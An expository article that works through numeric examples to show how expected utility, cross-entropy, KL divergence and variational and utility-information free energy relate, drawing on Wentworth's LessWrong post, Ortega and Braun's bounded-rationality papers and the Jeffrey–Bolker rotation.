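# How expected utility, cross-entropy and variational free energy are related in AI agents

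## Utility, entropy and free energy defined

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses among actions based on their likely outcomes, such as a person deciding whether to take an umbrella, a chess program, or a language model composing a reply. Economists and philosophers usually describe the agent's choices as maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Engineers who train machine-learning systems more often have the system minimise a cross-entropy, a measure from information theory of how badly one probability distribution fits another. In a third tradition, which runs from statistical physics through Bayesian statistics to neuroscience, researchers describe agents as minimising a free energy.

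The formulas look alike, and sometimes they express the same objective in different notation. In other cases, two agents with the same beliefs and preferences take different actions because they follow different formulas. The term "free energy" is also ambiguous. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) distinguishes two meanings: a trade-off between utility and the effort of deliberation, and an error measure that statisticians use for approximate inference.

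### Expected utility

A utility function U assigns a number to each outcome, and a higher number to an outcome that the agent prefers. Classical utilitarians such as Bentham meant an amount of pleasure by it. Contemporary decision theorists usually mean a measure of preference and nothing more. Since an action rarely settles what will happen, the agent also needs a predicted distribution Q, the probabilities of outcomes that it expects if it takes a given action. The expected utility of the action is the average of U under Q:

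EU = Σ Q(o) U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

For example, suppose three outcomes have utilities 2, 1 and 0. The agent can take the action "sure", which always gives the best outcome, or the action "spread", which gives the three outcomes with probabilities 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. The expected utility of "sure" is 2, and that of "spread" is 0.65 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 1.55, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes "sure".

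The utilities 2, 1 and 0 in the small case above come from a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with their probabilities. They assumed that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences are not circular, that a small enough change in probabilities never overturns a strict preference, and that mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change its preference between them. Any such agent has a utility function such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof constructs this function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome, 1 to the best, and to any outcome between them the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a lottery with chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst. In the small case,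 the middle outcome's utility of 1 is halfway between 0 and 2, which means only that the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and tossing a fair coin between the best and the worst.

Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, so the zero point and unit are arbitrary. For example, multiplying the utilities 2, 1 and 0 by 100 and adding 7 gives 207, 107 and 7. "Sure" then scores 207 and "spread" 162, so the agent still prefers "sure".

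Other changes to the utilities can alter which action is best, even when they keep the outcomes in the same order. An umbrella example from *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this. Rain has probability 0.6. Walking dry without an umbrella is worth 10, walking dry with one is worth 5, and getting wet is worth 0, so taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The ranking changes because the middle outcome was halfway between the worst and the best and is now only a third of the way up. An action that guarantees the best outcome, such as "sure", stays ahead of "spread" under any order-preserving change.

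An agent that only compares expected utilities with each other can measure utility in any unit. But the choice of unit matters when a formula adds utility to an entropy, because entropy has its own unit.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Suppose that someone has to record a long run of outcomes in binary code and wants the record to be short. Frequent outcomes should get short codewords. With probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 do the job: their lengths are 1, 2 and 2 bits, and the average length is 1.5 bits. Each length equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the outcome's probability. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that no code can beat the average of these lengths over a long run without losing information. That least average length is the entropy of the distribution:

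H(Q) = −Σ Q(o) log Q(o).

From here on, log means the natural logarithm, and entropy is measured in nats, except in the next example with binary codewords, which uses bits. One bit is 0.693 nats. Entropy also measures uncertainty. The action "sure" has entropy 0 because its outcome is certain and needs no record. The action "spread" has entropy 0.65 × 0.431 + 0.25 × 1.386 + 0.10 × 2.303 = 0.857 nats. The maximum for three outcomes is log 3 = 1.099 nats, reached only when all three are equally likely.

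Now let the coder make a mistake and design the code for a distribution P when the outcomes actually follow Q. The average length becomes the cross-entropy,

H(Q,P) = −Σ Q(o) log P(o).

Take Q to be 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 again, and let the coder believe that the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4, 1/2. The codewords now have lengths 2, 2 and 1, and the average is 1.75 bits, a quarter of a bit more than necessary. This waste is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

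KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(o) log [Q(o)/P(o)].

Cross-entropy is thus the unavoidable length plus the waste:

H(Q,P) = H(Q) + KL(Q‖P).

The waste, KL(Q‖P), is never negative. For any positive number t, log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting P(o)/Q(o) for t and averaging under Q shows that the average of log [P(o)/Q(o)], which is −KL(Q‖P), is at most zero. It equals zero only when P and Q are the same.

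KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so it is not a true distance, though people often call it one. If Q is a biased coin with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and P is a fair coin, then KL(Q‖P) is about 0.37 nats and KL(P‖Q) is about 0.51 nats.

| Quantity | Biased coin tossed, code for fair coin | Fair coin tossed, code for biased coin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Entropy of the coin tossed | 0.325 | 0.693 |
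| KL divergence | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.693 | 1.204 |

The code for the biased coin has a long codeword, of 2.303 nats, for the rare side. A fair coin lands on that side half the time, so using this code for a fair coin gives a high average code length. The excess over the best code's average length is the KL divergence. KL(sure‖spread) is −log 0.65 = 0.431 nats, but KL(spread‖sure) is infinite because a code for "sure" has no codeword for the outcomes that "sure" rules out.

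When the distribution Q that generates the data is fixed, cross-entropy and KL divergence vary in the same way, according to lecture slides from the University of Illinois. They differ only by the constant H(Q), so fitting a model P to the data by minimising either one gives the same model. This equivalence can fail when an agent chooses an action, because the action changes Q and, with it, H(Q).

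Minimising cross-entropy and minimising KL divergence give different results when P is uniform. If P gives each of the three outcomes probability 1/3, H(Q,P) is 1.099 for every action, so an agent minimising cross-entropy has no reason to prefer "sure" or "spread". An agent minimising KL divergence chooses "spread", because the divergence is 1.099 − 0.857 = 0.242 for "spread" and 1.099 for "sure". The results differ because KL divergence subtracts the entropy of Q from the cross-entropy, and that entropy is 0 for "sure" and 0.857 for "spread".

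### Variational free energy

Free energy entered statistics as a tool for working out beliefs, without reference to preferences. Gottwald and Braun use the example of a farmer who wants to infer the quality of the soil from the crop. Suppose the soil is good with probability 0.6, and a high yield has probability 0.8 on good soil and 0.3 on poor soil. The farmer sees a high yield. The joint probability of good soil and a high yield is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and that of poor soil and a high yield is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. These add up to 0.60, the model's overall probability of a high yield, which statisticians call the evidence. Dividing each joint probability by the evidence gives the Bayesian posterior, the farmer's new beliefs, which are 0.8 for good soil and 0.2 for poor.

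With two kinds of soil the sum is trivial. With a hundred hidden yes-or-no variables it has 2^100 terms, and no computer can go through them. Variational inference avoids the sum by turning the calculation into a search. Write x for the observation, z for the hidden state and p(x,z) for their joint probability under the model. Pick a trial distribution q over z, and score it by its variational free energy:

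F(q) = Σ q(z) [log q(z) − log p(x,z)].

This needs only the joint probabilities, which the model supplies directly. Three lines show what minimising it achieves. Since p(x,z) = p(z|x) p(x),

F(q) = Σ q(z) [log q(z) − log p(z|x) − log p(x)]

= KL(q‖p(z|x)) − log p(x)

≥ −log p(x), with equality only when q(z) = p(z|x).

Free energy is therefore lowest when the beliefs equal the posterior, and its minimum value is minus the log evidence. For the farmer, this minimum is −log 0.60 = 0.511. If the farmer ignores the harvest and keeps the old beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4, the free energy is 0.615. The excess of 0.105 is the KL divergence of those beliefs from the posterior (the last digits differ because of rounding).

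The search usually covers only a convenient family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and returns the member with the smallest divergence from the posterior. Even that member may be a poor approximation. Gottwald and Braun credit the method to Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. Signs differ between papers. Neal and Hinton, in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, maximise a function that resembles negative free energy, and machine-learning papers now commonly call −F the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because it cannot exceed log p(x).

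The definition of F also works with any fixed positive function φ(z) in place of p(x,z), whether or not φ sums to one. By the same argument, F is smallest when q equals φ divided by its sum, and its minimum value is minus the log of that sum. If φ sums to one, F is KL(q‖φ).

Splitting the logarithm gives the form that explains the vocabulary:

F(q) = −Σ q(z) log φ(z) − H(q).

The first term is the average energy, where the energy of a state is −log φ(z), which is low when φ(z) is high. The second term, which is subtracted, is the entropy of q. At the farmer's posterior, the average energy is 1.011 and the entropy is 0.500, which gives the free energy of 0.511 found above. Minimizing the average energy alone would put all belief on good soil and lower the energy to 0.734. The entropy would then be zero, so the free energy would rise from 0.511 to 0.734. The entropy term therefore keeps q from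 putting all its probability on the single most probable state.

In thermodynamics, Helmholtz free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy (E − TS). It measures the most work a system can do at constant temperature and volume. Variational free energy has the same form with the temperature set to one, which Gottwald and Braun give as the main reason for the shared name.

Free energy can also be read as a code length. Suppose a sender transmits the farmer's observation by drawing a soil type from q, sending it, and then sending the yield in a code suited to that soil. The average length of this message is the energy term. The sender can use the bits of another message to determine the draw, and a receiver who has decoded the yield can work out q and recover those bits. They amount to H(q) on average, so the average net length is F. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning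 and Bits-Back Coding*, trace this scheme to Wallace in 1990 and to Hinton and van Camp in 1993. At the posterior, the farmer's message has a net length of 0.511 nats, exactly the length of a direct code for the yield.

The farmer's calculation doesn't depend on what the farmer wants, because the function φ came from a model of soil and crops, and q was a belief. To use a cross-entropy or a free energy for choosing actions, a theorist has to add preferences, usually by exponentiating utilities to get a target distribution or a reference function, and let the agent's action determine the distribution being scored. The entropy of that distribution affects some objectives but not others. "Sure" has expected utility 2 and entropy 0, while "spread" has expected utility 1.55 and entropy 0.857. Which of these objectives lead an agent to take the same action, and under what conditions?

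## Expected utility rewritten as a cross-entropy

Expected utility and cross-entropy recommend the same action whenever the cross-entropy compares the agent's predicted outcomes with a target built from its utilities. To build this target distribution P, give each outcome the weight exp(βU(o)), where the inverse temperature β is any positive number, and divide by the sum of the weights:

P(o) = exp(βU(o)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(βU(o)).

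The best code for P then gives o a codeword of length

−log P(o) = log Z − βU(o).

Better outcomes have shorter codewords. Averaging both sides over the predicted distribution Q of an action gives

H(Q,P) = log Z − β × EU.

The term log Z depends on the utilities and on β, but it is the same for every action. Ranking actions from highest to lowest expected utility therefore gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest cross-entropy. The difference in cross-entropy between two actions is β times the difference in their expected utility.

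With utilities 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the weights are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Their sum Z is 11.107, log Z is 2.408, and P is 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The cross-entropy is log Z minus the expected utility, which is 2.408 − 2 = 0.408 for "sure" and 2.408 − 1.55 = 0.858 for "spread". An agent therefore chooses "sure" whether it minimises cross-entropy or maximises expected utility.

Other values of β give other targets and the same choice:

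| β | P (best, middle, worst) | H(sure,P) | H(spread,P) | Gap |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | 1.002 | 1.047 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 0.680 | 0.905 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.408 | 0.858 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 | 0.051 | 1.401 | 1.350 |

At β = 0 the target is uniform and the two actions tie. A negative β would reverse the ranking.

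Since every positive β works, the agent's preferences do not fully determine P. They fix only that the middle outcome is halfway between the other two. In P, this means that the middle probability must be the geometric mean of the other two, as it is in every row of the table. Whoever writes down P must choose separately whether the best outcome is 2.7 times as probable as the middle one (β = 1) or 20 times (β = 3).

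### Utility as description length

John Wentworth's LessWrong post *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) uses this identity to explain what optimisation is. His example is building a house. If a code is suited to a model in which there is probably a house, a world with a finished house has a short description and a world with piles of lumber has a long one. The builder shortens the description by turning the lumber into a house.

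In the general version, the agent controls some parameter of the world and changes it to lower the average code length of the resulting state. The code is fixed and suited to a model of the desired world, which may describe the actual world badly. Any such model gives a utility function if the utility of a state is set to its log-probability under the model. For the other direction, Wentworth relies on the freedom to rescale and shift utilities, and he points out that each utility function has a family of equivalent models, one for each positive scale factor β. The identity holds whether the agent predicts the distribution Q by conditioning on its choice, as in evidential decision theory, or by treating the choice as an intervention, as in causal decision theory.

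Wentworth concludes that one can interpret any expected utility maximiser as "trying to make the world look like a particular model". He supports this by splitting the cross-entropy into entropy and KL divergence and holding the entropy fixed. The interpretation can fail when the entropy varies, as it does between "sure" and "spread" in the running example. At β = 1, the model P assigns the outcomes probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities under "spread" (0.65, 0.25 and 0.10) are very close to P and those under "sure" are not, yet "sure" has the lower cross-entropy.

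P also depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Suppose the worst outcome is split into ten versions, each with utility 0. Z is now 7.389 + 2.718 + 10 = 20.107, and P assigns the ten versions a total probability of 0.497, against 0.367 for the best outcome. The cross-entropies become 1.001 for "sure" and 1.451 for "spread", still 0.45 apart, so the agent's choice doesn't change. But if outcomes followed P, the worst one would now happen about half the time.

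A commenter called localdeity raised a different objection, about how informative a shorter description is. In localdeity's example, a world takes 100 bits to specify, and an agent assigns utility 0 to a quarter of its states and 1 to the rest. Confining the world to the states the agent likes reduces the 100 bits only to 99.58, however terrible the other states are. Wentworth replied that this was an advantage, because an agent with such a large target is easy to satisfy. He added that compression is a meaningful measure of the size of a change, whereas utility is not, because its unit is arbitrary.

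The identity weakens the second half of that reply, because the saving in average code length is β times the gain in expected utility, and β is as arbitrary as the unit of utility. If all states are equally likely at first, confining the world to the liked ones raises expected utility from 0.75 to 1, which saves 0.25 nats at β = 1 but 25 nats at β = 100. Localdeity's reduction of 0.42 bits doesn't depend on β because it measures a fall in entropy, which is not the quantity an expected utility maximiser lowers.

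### The order of the arguments

The equivalence holds for H(Q,P) but not for H(P,Q). In the comments on Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (2018), one reader proposed turning utilities into a distribution by exponentiating them, and another replied with a counterexample. The world has two states, with utilities 0.001 and 0. Action A produces the better state with probability 0.99, and action B produces it with probability 0.50. With β = 1, P assigns the states probabilities of 0.50025 and 0.49975. H(P,A) is then 2.31 and H(P,B) is 0.69, so minimizing cross-entropy in this order selects B, although A has the higher expected utility.

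In the correct order A is slightly better, with H(A,P) = 0.69266 and H(B,P) = 0.69315. The critic accepted this but objected that people doing inference do not normally write the cross-entropy that way round. That is true, because a statistician fitting a model varies the model while the data stay fixed, and puts the model second. An agent has a fixed target and varies the distribution of outcomes. That distribution goes first because the average has to run over the outcomes, which are what actually happens.

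H(P,Q) is smallest when Q equals P, so an agent that minimised it would try to reproduce the target. B nearly matches the target, because B is a fair coin and P is close to one. The swapped order also makes the choice depend on β. At β = 10,000, the better state has a target probability of 0.99995, and the agent chooses A under both orders. For the running example at β = 1, the swapped cross-entropy is 0.833 for "spread" and infinite for "sure", because "sure" gives zero probability to two outcomes that have positive probability under P.

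### Utilities without an upper limit

The derivation divides by Z, so Z must be finite, which it always is when there are finitely many outcomes with finite utilities. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked about an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. This agent's utility has no upper limit, so it has no best possible world. But a codeword's length can't be less than zero, so the code must have a shortest codeword, which would belong to a best possible world.

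This problem makes Z infinite in the formula. If X paperclips have utility X, the weights exp(βX) grow without limit. Wentworth observes that the sum is also infinite if every whole number of paperclips has utility 1, so an upper limit on utility is not enough to prevent the problem. Z can be finite when utilities fall without limit. If X paperclips have utility −X, the weights exp(−βX) sum to 1/(1 − exp(−β)).

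Wentworth approaches the infinite case through finite ones. He allows only worlds with fewer than n paperclips, finds the code, and then lets n grow. At β = 1 and n = 10, a world with five paperclips has a codeword of 4.46 nats and a world with none has one of 9.46. At n = 1,000, the lengths are 994.46 and 999.46. Each world's codeword grows without limit, but the difference stays at 5 nats. Wentworth therefore drops log Z, the part that grows, and keeps −βX as a length relative to a reference point. He calls what remains an improper distribution, meaning a set of weights with an infinite sum, and notes that Bayesian statisticians already use these. Information theorists do something similar with real numbers, which would take infinitely many bits to write out exactly.

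This is enough to rank actions whose expected utilities are finite, if one takes the steps in the right order. For example, suppose one action yields exactly five paperclips and another yields a random number that averages ten and has no upper limit. For every cap n, the second action has some chance of exceeding the cap, where the code has no codeword, so its cross-entropy is infinite and the first action ranks higher. To get the right ranking, one has to drop log Z from each codeword length and let n go to infinity before averaging. The scores are then −5β and −10β, and the second action ranks higher because its score is lower.

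The answer is much less satisfying as an account of describing the world. The "length" −βX is utility with its sign changed, and it is negative, which a codeword's length cannot be. Another commenter, Sonata Green, raised a related problem with the example of someone who wants a wall with as many cubbyholes as possible. If each extra hole must shorten the codeword by a whole number of symbols, the code runs out of shorter codewords after finitely many holes. Wentworth referred Green to his answer to Kokotajlo, but under that answer there is no longer an actual code. There is also no longer a probability model for the world to resemble, because weights with an infinite sum are not probabilities.

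Expected utility can be undefined, in which case it gives no ranking of policies for a cross-entropy to reproduce. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, studied an agent whose hypotheses about its environment include all computable functions. He showed, under assumptions that include one he calls possibly "not-so-plausible", that if the agent's utility is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

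### From probabilities to utilities

The logarithm in these formulas can also be derived from axioms. In *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, Ortega and Braun (2010) asked what utility function one could attribute to a system whose behaviour is described by a probability distribution. They required utilities to be real numbers and to add up, apart from a constant, so that the utility of coffee and a croissant is the utility of coffee plus the utility of a croissant given the coffee. They also required more probable events to always have higher utility.

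These requirements force the utility of an event to be

U(A) = τ log P(A) + c,

with τ positive and c arbitrary. (The paper writes α for τ and β for c.) To see why, set c to zero and let f(p) be the utility of an event with probability p. If n events in a row each have probability p given the earlier ones, the probability of all of them is pⁿ, and additivity makes their joint utility n times f(p). Hence f(pⁿ) = n f(p). For example, one head on a fair coin has probability 1/2 and three heads in a row have probability 1/8, so f(1/8) must be three times f(1/2).

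The ordering requirement extends this to probabilities that are not exact powers of each other. For any p and q between 0 and 1 and any positive whole number n, there is a whole number m for which pⁿ lies between qᵐ and qᵐ⁺¹. Taking logarithms shows that log p / log q lies between m/n and (m+1)/n. Since f preserves order, n f(p) also lies between m f(q) and (m+1) f(q), so f(p)/f(q) lies in the same interval. The interval has width 1/n, and n can be arbitrarily large, so the two ratios are equal. Therefore f(p) is a constant times log p, and the constant is positive because more probable events have higher utility.

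*A conversion between utility and information*, by Ortega and Braun, contains an earlier version of the argument. It also includes the step Wentworth takes, which converts given desirabilities to probabilities by rescaling, shifting and exponentiating them. Ortega and Braun state this for any countable set of outcomes whose desirabilities have an upper limit. That condition is too weak, because infinitely many outcomes with equal utility meet it but can't be given probabilities this way. The 2010 paper avoids the problem by assuming finitely many outcomes.

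Ortega and Braun's formula is the same as Wentworth's, but the premises differ. Wentworth starts with a utility function and doesn't change the agent's beliefs. P serves only to rewrite the utilities, so nobody has to expect outcomes to follow it. Ortega and Braun start with the probabilities of what the system does and treat a higher probability as a sign of greater desirability. This is a substantive assumption, and it is doubtful wherever events are outside the agent's control.

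In one of Ortega and Braun's simulations, a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and an agent learns to predict it, estimating the probability of heads as (n+1)/(t+2) after n heads in t tosses. Ortega and Braun define the agent's reward as the log-probability that its own distribution gives to what happens, so its expected reward is minus the cross-entropy between the actual distribution and the agent's. As the agent learns, the KL divergence falls to zero and the cross-entropy settles at the coin's entropy, which is 0.325 nats per toss. The agent reduces the cross-entropy by changing its own distribution, whereas in Wentworth's construction it does so by changing the world to fit a fixed target. Under the conversion rule, an agent that has learned about the bias also counts heads as more desirable than tails, whether or not it has any use for heads.

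The axioms also cover groups of outcomes, and for these they give results that no expected utility maximiser would accept. In the example with ten versions of the worst outcome, the event "one of the ten happens" is more probable under P than the best outcome. If τ = 1 and c is chosen so that the single outcomes keep their utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the conversion gives this event a utility of log 10 ≈ 2.303, higher than the best outcome's 2. A von Neumann–Morgenstern agent would assign it 0, because every version is worth 0.

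### The Jeffrey–Bolker rotation

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Adele Lopez linked it to the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, another way of trading belief against utility. Alex Mennen replied that he did not see the connection, because the rotation starts from the agent's beliefs and multiplies them by utility, while Wentworth's P comes from utility alone. Mennen was right that the constructions differ, as the running example shows.

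The rotation is named after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in whose decision theory an agent has preferences among propositions, including propositions about its own actions. Each proposition E has a probability p(E) and a desirability V(E), which is the expected utility given that E is true. Each proposition is a point on a graph with p(E) on the horizontal axis and the product s(E) = p(E)V(E) on the vertical axis, so V(E) is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. Rotating the graph changes both coordinates of every point but keeps the slopes in the same order, as long as every p stays positive. Other linear changes that do not flip the graph have the same effect. The agent's preferences therefore fit many different pairs of beliefs and utilities.

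A simple change of this kind replaces p by p + s and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Each outcome's probability is multiplied by 1 + U before rescaling, which is 3, 2 or 1 in the running example. The predicted probabilities for "spread" move from 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10 to 0.765, 0.196 and 0.039. Up to a common scale, the utilities become U/(1 + U), or 0.667, 0.5 and 0. "Sure" now scores 0.667 and "spread" 0.608, so the agent still prefers "sure". The agent expects better outcomes from "spread" than before, but the new utilities offset this by narrowing the gap between the best outcome and the middle one.

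The exponential construction leaves Q unchanged. In every row of the table above, "spread" has the same predicted outcomes, and only the notation for the utilities changes. The rotation changes the beliefs, so it is unavailable in the von Neumann–Morgenstern setting, where the probabilities of the lotteries are given. With those probabilities fixed, an agent with utilities 0.667, 0.5 and 0 would be indifferent between the middle outcome and a 75 per cent chance of the best one (and otherwise the worst), whereas the original agent is indifferent at 50 per cent.

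The two constructions also fail under different conditions. Mixing some utility into the probabilities multiplies p by a factor a + bV. If V is unbounded both above and below, any nonzero b gives some propositions a negative probability. The exponential construction always gives positive weights, so it fails only if their sum is infinite and they can't be normalized.

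## Adding a cost for departing from a reference distribution

If an agent could give the three outcomes any probabilities it liked, maximising expected utility would lead it to put all the probability on the best one. Minimising the cross-entropy to P would do the same. An agent spreads its choices over several outcomes if its objective also includes a cost for concentrating them. The utility-information free energy has such a cost. It starts from a reference distribution p0, which describes the agent's default behaviour, and subtracts from expected utility a penalty for departing from it:

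F(p) = Σ p(o) U(o) − τ KL(p‖p0).

The agent chooses p to maximize F. The temperature τ, which is positive for now, converts nats of departure from the reference distribution into units of utility. At τ = 1, a departure of one nat lowers F as much as losing one unit of expected utility. Multiplying every utility by 100 without changing τ would therefore make the penalty a hundred times smaller relative to expected utility.

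*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) uses this objective to model an agent that can't examine all its options. The agent's choice probabilities are p0 before it deliberates and p afterwards, and the KL term penalizes the deliberation.

### The best distribution and its value

Finding the maximum takes no calculus. Let β = 1/τ as before, and define

p\*(o) = p0(o) exp(βU(o)) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(o) exp(βU(o)).

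Taking logarithms and solving for the utility gives U(o) = τ log [p\*(o)/p0(o)] + τ log Z. Substituting this into F gives

F(p) = τ log Z + τ Σ p(o) log [p\*(o)/p0(o)] − τ Σ p(o) log [p(o)/p0(o)]

= τ log Z − τ KL(p‖p\*).

The reference probabilities cancel in the last step. The term τ log Z is the same for every p, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when p = p\*. F therefore has a single maximiser, p\*, which physicists call the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Its maximum is

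V = τ log Z,

the soft value of the decision.

Suppose the agent can choose freely among the three outcomes and p0 gives each probability 1/3. At β = 1, Z is 11.107/3 = 3.702, and p\* is 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These are the probabilities of the target distribution P, because a uniform reference cancels during normalisation. The expected utility is 1.575, the penalty for departing from the reference is 0.266, and the soft value is the difference, 1.309.

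| β | p\* (best, middle, worst) | Expected utility | KL from reference | Soft value |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | 1.067 | 0.003 | 1.033 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.575 | 0.266 | 1.309 |
| 5 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.000 | 1.993 | 1.058 | 1.782 |

The free energy also ranks distributions that are not optimal. At β = 1, "sure" scores 2 − 1.099 = 0.901 and "spread" scores 1.55 − 0.242 = 1.308. An agent choosing between these two would now take "spread", although its expected utility is lower.

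### Why the cost is a KL divergence

A different measure of departure would give a different optimum. If the cost were the sum of the squared differences between p and p0, the agent would choose probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 at τ = 1, and the worst outcome would never occur. Gottwald and Braun single out the KL divergence by requiring that a decision's total cost be the same whether the agent makes it in one step or several. At β = 1, for example, the agent could first decide between the best outcome and the other two, which costs 0.229 nats. With probability 0.335 it would then decide between the middle outcome and the worst, which costs another 0.111 nats. The average total is 0.229 + 0.335 × 0.111 = 0.266 nats, the same as for a single step.

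One objection is that an agent without enough time to maximise U is even less able to maximise F, which is a harder problem. Accounting for that extra work creates a third problem, and so on without end. Gottwald and Braun suggest that the agent need not know about F, because an observer can describe its choices as an optimal trade-off even if the agent never calculates one.

Ortega and colleagues describe a procedure in which the agent draws a candidate from p0, accepts it with probability exp(β(U − Umax)), where Umax is the highest attainable utility, and draws again if it rejects it. The accepted choices follow p\* exactly. The agent has to know how good the best option is, but not which option it is. At β = 1, it accepts the three outcomes with probabilities 1, 0.368 and 0.135 and needs two draws on average. At β = 5, it needs 2.98 draws on average. Gottwald and Braun acknowledge that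 the cost depends only on p0 and p, and not on how the agent gets from one to the other, so the theory can't show how to trade time against memory.

The reference distribution can also stop an outcome's total probability from depending on how finely it is divided. Splitting the worst outcome into ten versions raised its total probability under P from 0.090 to 0.497. If p0 gives each version probability 1/30, so that together they keep the original 1/3, Z does not change and the total stays at 0.090. But if p0 is uniform over all twelve outcomes, the total rises to 0.497 again, so someone still has to decide which outcomes count as equally likely by default.

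### Large and small β

The odds between any two outcomes under p\* are their odds under p0 multiplied by exp(β × the difference in utility). At β = 5, a difference of one unit multiplies the odds by about 148. As β grows, the probability of the best outcome approaches 1 and the agent's behaviour approaches expected utility maximisation. The soft value V approaches the highest utility, since Z is at most exp(βUmax) and at least p0(best) exp(βUmax). For the three outcomes, V therefore lies between 2 − 1.099/β and 2.

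This limit has an exception when p0 gives an outcome zero probability. p\* then also gives it zero probability, at every β, because moving any probability there would incur an infinite penalty. The agent therefore maximises expected utility only among outcomes that have nonzero probability under p0. p0 also determines how p\* divides probability among equally good outcomes. Ortega and colleagues give the limit as a uniform distribution over the best outcomes, but this holds only if p0 gives those outcomes equal probabilities. If one of them is twice as probable as another under p0, it is also twice as probable under p\*.

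As β approaches zero, the penalty dominates and p\* approaches p0. The soft value approaches the average utility under p0, which is 1 for the three outcomes. For small β, the soft value is approximately that average plus β/2 times the variance of the utility under p0. The variance here is 2/3, so the approximation gives 1.033 at β = 0.1, as in the table.

The limit of the soft value depends on using a KL divergence rather than only an entropy. In their 2010 paper, Ortega and Braun instead used the free utility, which is expected utility plus τ times the entropy of p. With a uniform reference, this has the same maximiser, because the KL divergence is then log 3 minus the entropy. But its maximum is τ log Σ exp(βU), which grows without limit as β approaches zero. At β = 0.1 it is 12.02, six times the utility of the best outcome. An agent guaranteed a utility of 2 would have no reason to exchange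 it for this decision, which can yield at most 2.

### The soft value as a certainty equivalent

In economics, a gamble's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that someone would accept in exchange for it. The soft value serves as the certainty equivalent of a decision. For example, at β = 1, a choice between the middle and worst outcomes with equal reference probabilities has a soft value of 0.620. If we replace that pair with a single outcome that has utility 0.620 and the pair's combined reference probability of 2/3, the soft value of the whole decision is still 1.309. An agent can use this property to plan several steps ahead by working backwards from the last decision.

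The soft value rises with β, because its slope is KL(p\*‖p0)/β², which is never negative. In Ortega and Braun (2012), *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, and in the 2015 paper, β takes negative values as well. The soft value then runs from the lowest utility at β = −∞, through the average under p0 at β = 0, to the highest utility at β = +∞. (One corollary in the 2012 paper omits p0 from Z, but the formulas in its summary include it.)

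| β | Soft value, uniform reference | Soft value, "spread" as reference |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −5 | 0.218 | 0.457 |
| −1 | 0.691 | 1.273 |
| 0 (limit) | 1.000 | 1.550 |
| 1 | 1.309 | 1.720 |
| 5 | 1.782 | 1.914 |

When β is negative, τ is also negative, so the KL term in F is added rather than subtracted. The same derivation holds, but p\* now minimises F. Ortega and Braun interpret this in two ways. If p describes the agent's own actions, the agent is "anti-rational" and, in the limit, always picks the worst option. If p describes what the world will do, the agent is pessimistic and shifts its beliefs towards bad outcomes.

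The pessimist is the more useful case. Suppose that the agent takes "spread" and its model gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. At β = −1, it evaluates the action as though the probabilities were 0.314, 0.329 and 0.357, then adds a small amount for how far these are from its model. This gives a value of 1.273, compared with an expected utility of 1.55. The agent still prefers "spread" to getting the middle outcome, with utility 1, for certain. At β = −5, the value of "spread" falls to 0.457 and the agent takes the middle outcome. Ortega and Braun connect this behaviour with robust control, in which engineers design a controller to perform acceptably even if its model is wrong. As β approaches −∞, the value of an action approaches the utility of its worst possible outcome.

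Such an agent can still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. For a fixed negative β, ranking gambles by soft value gives the same order as ranking them by the average of −exp(βU). At β = −1, this average is −0.135 for "sure", −0.280 for "spread" and −0.368 for the middle outcome. The agent therefore maximises expected utility, with −exp(βU) rather than U as its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

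Pessimism also helps explain the formula when β is positive. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) proves that maximising F is equivalent to playing a game against an imaginary adversary. The agent chooses p, and the adversary then subtracts a cost from the utility of each outcome, incurring a penalty that grows exponentially with the cost. At β = 1, the adversary's best cost for an outcome is log [p(o)/p0(o)], which is positive for outcomes that are more likely under p than under the reference p0 and negative for those that are less likely.

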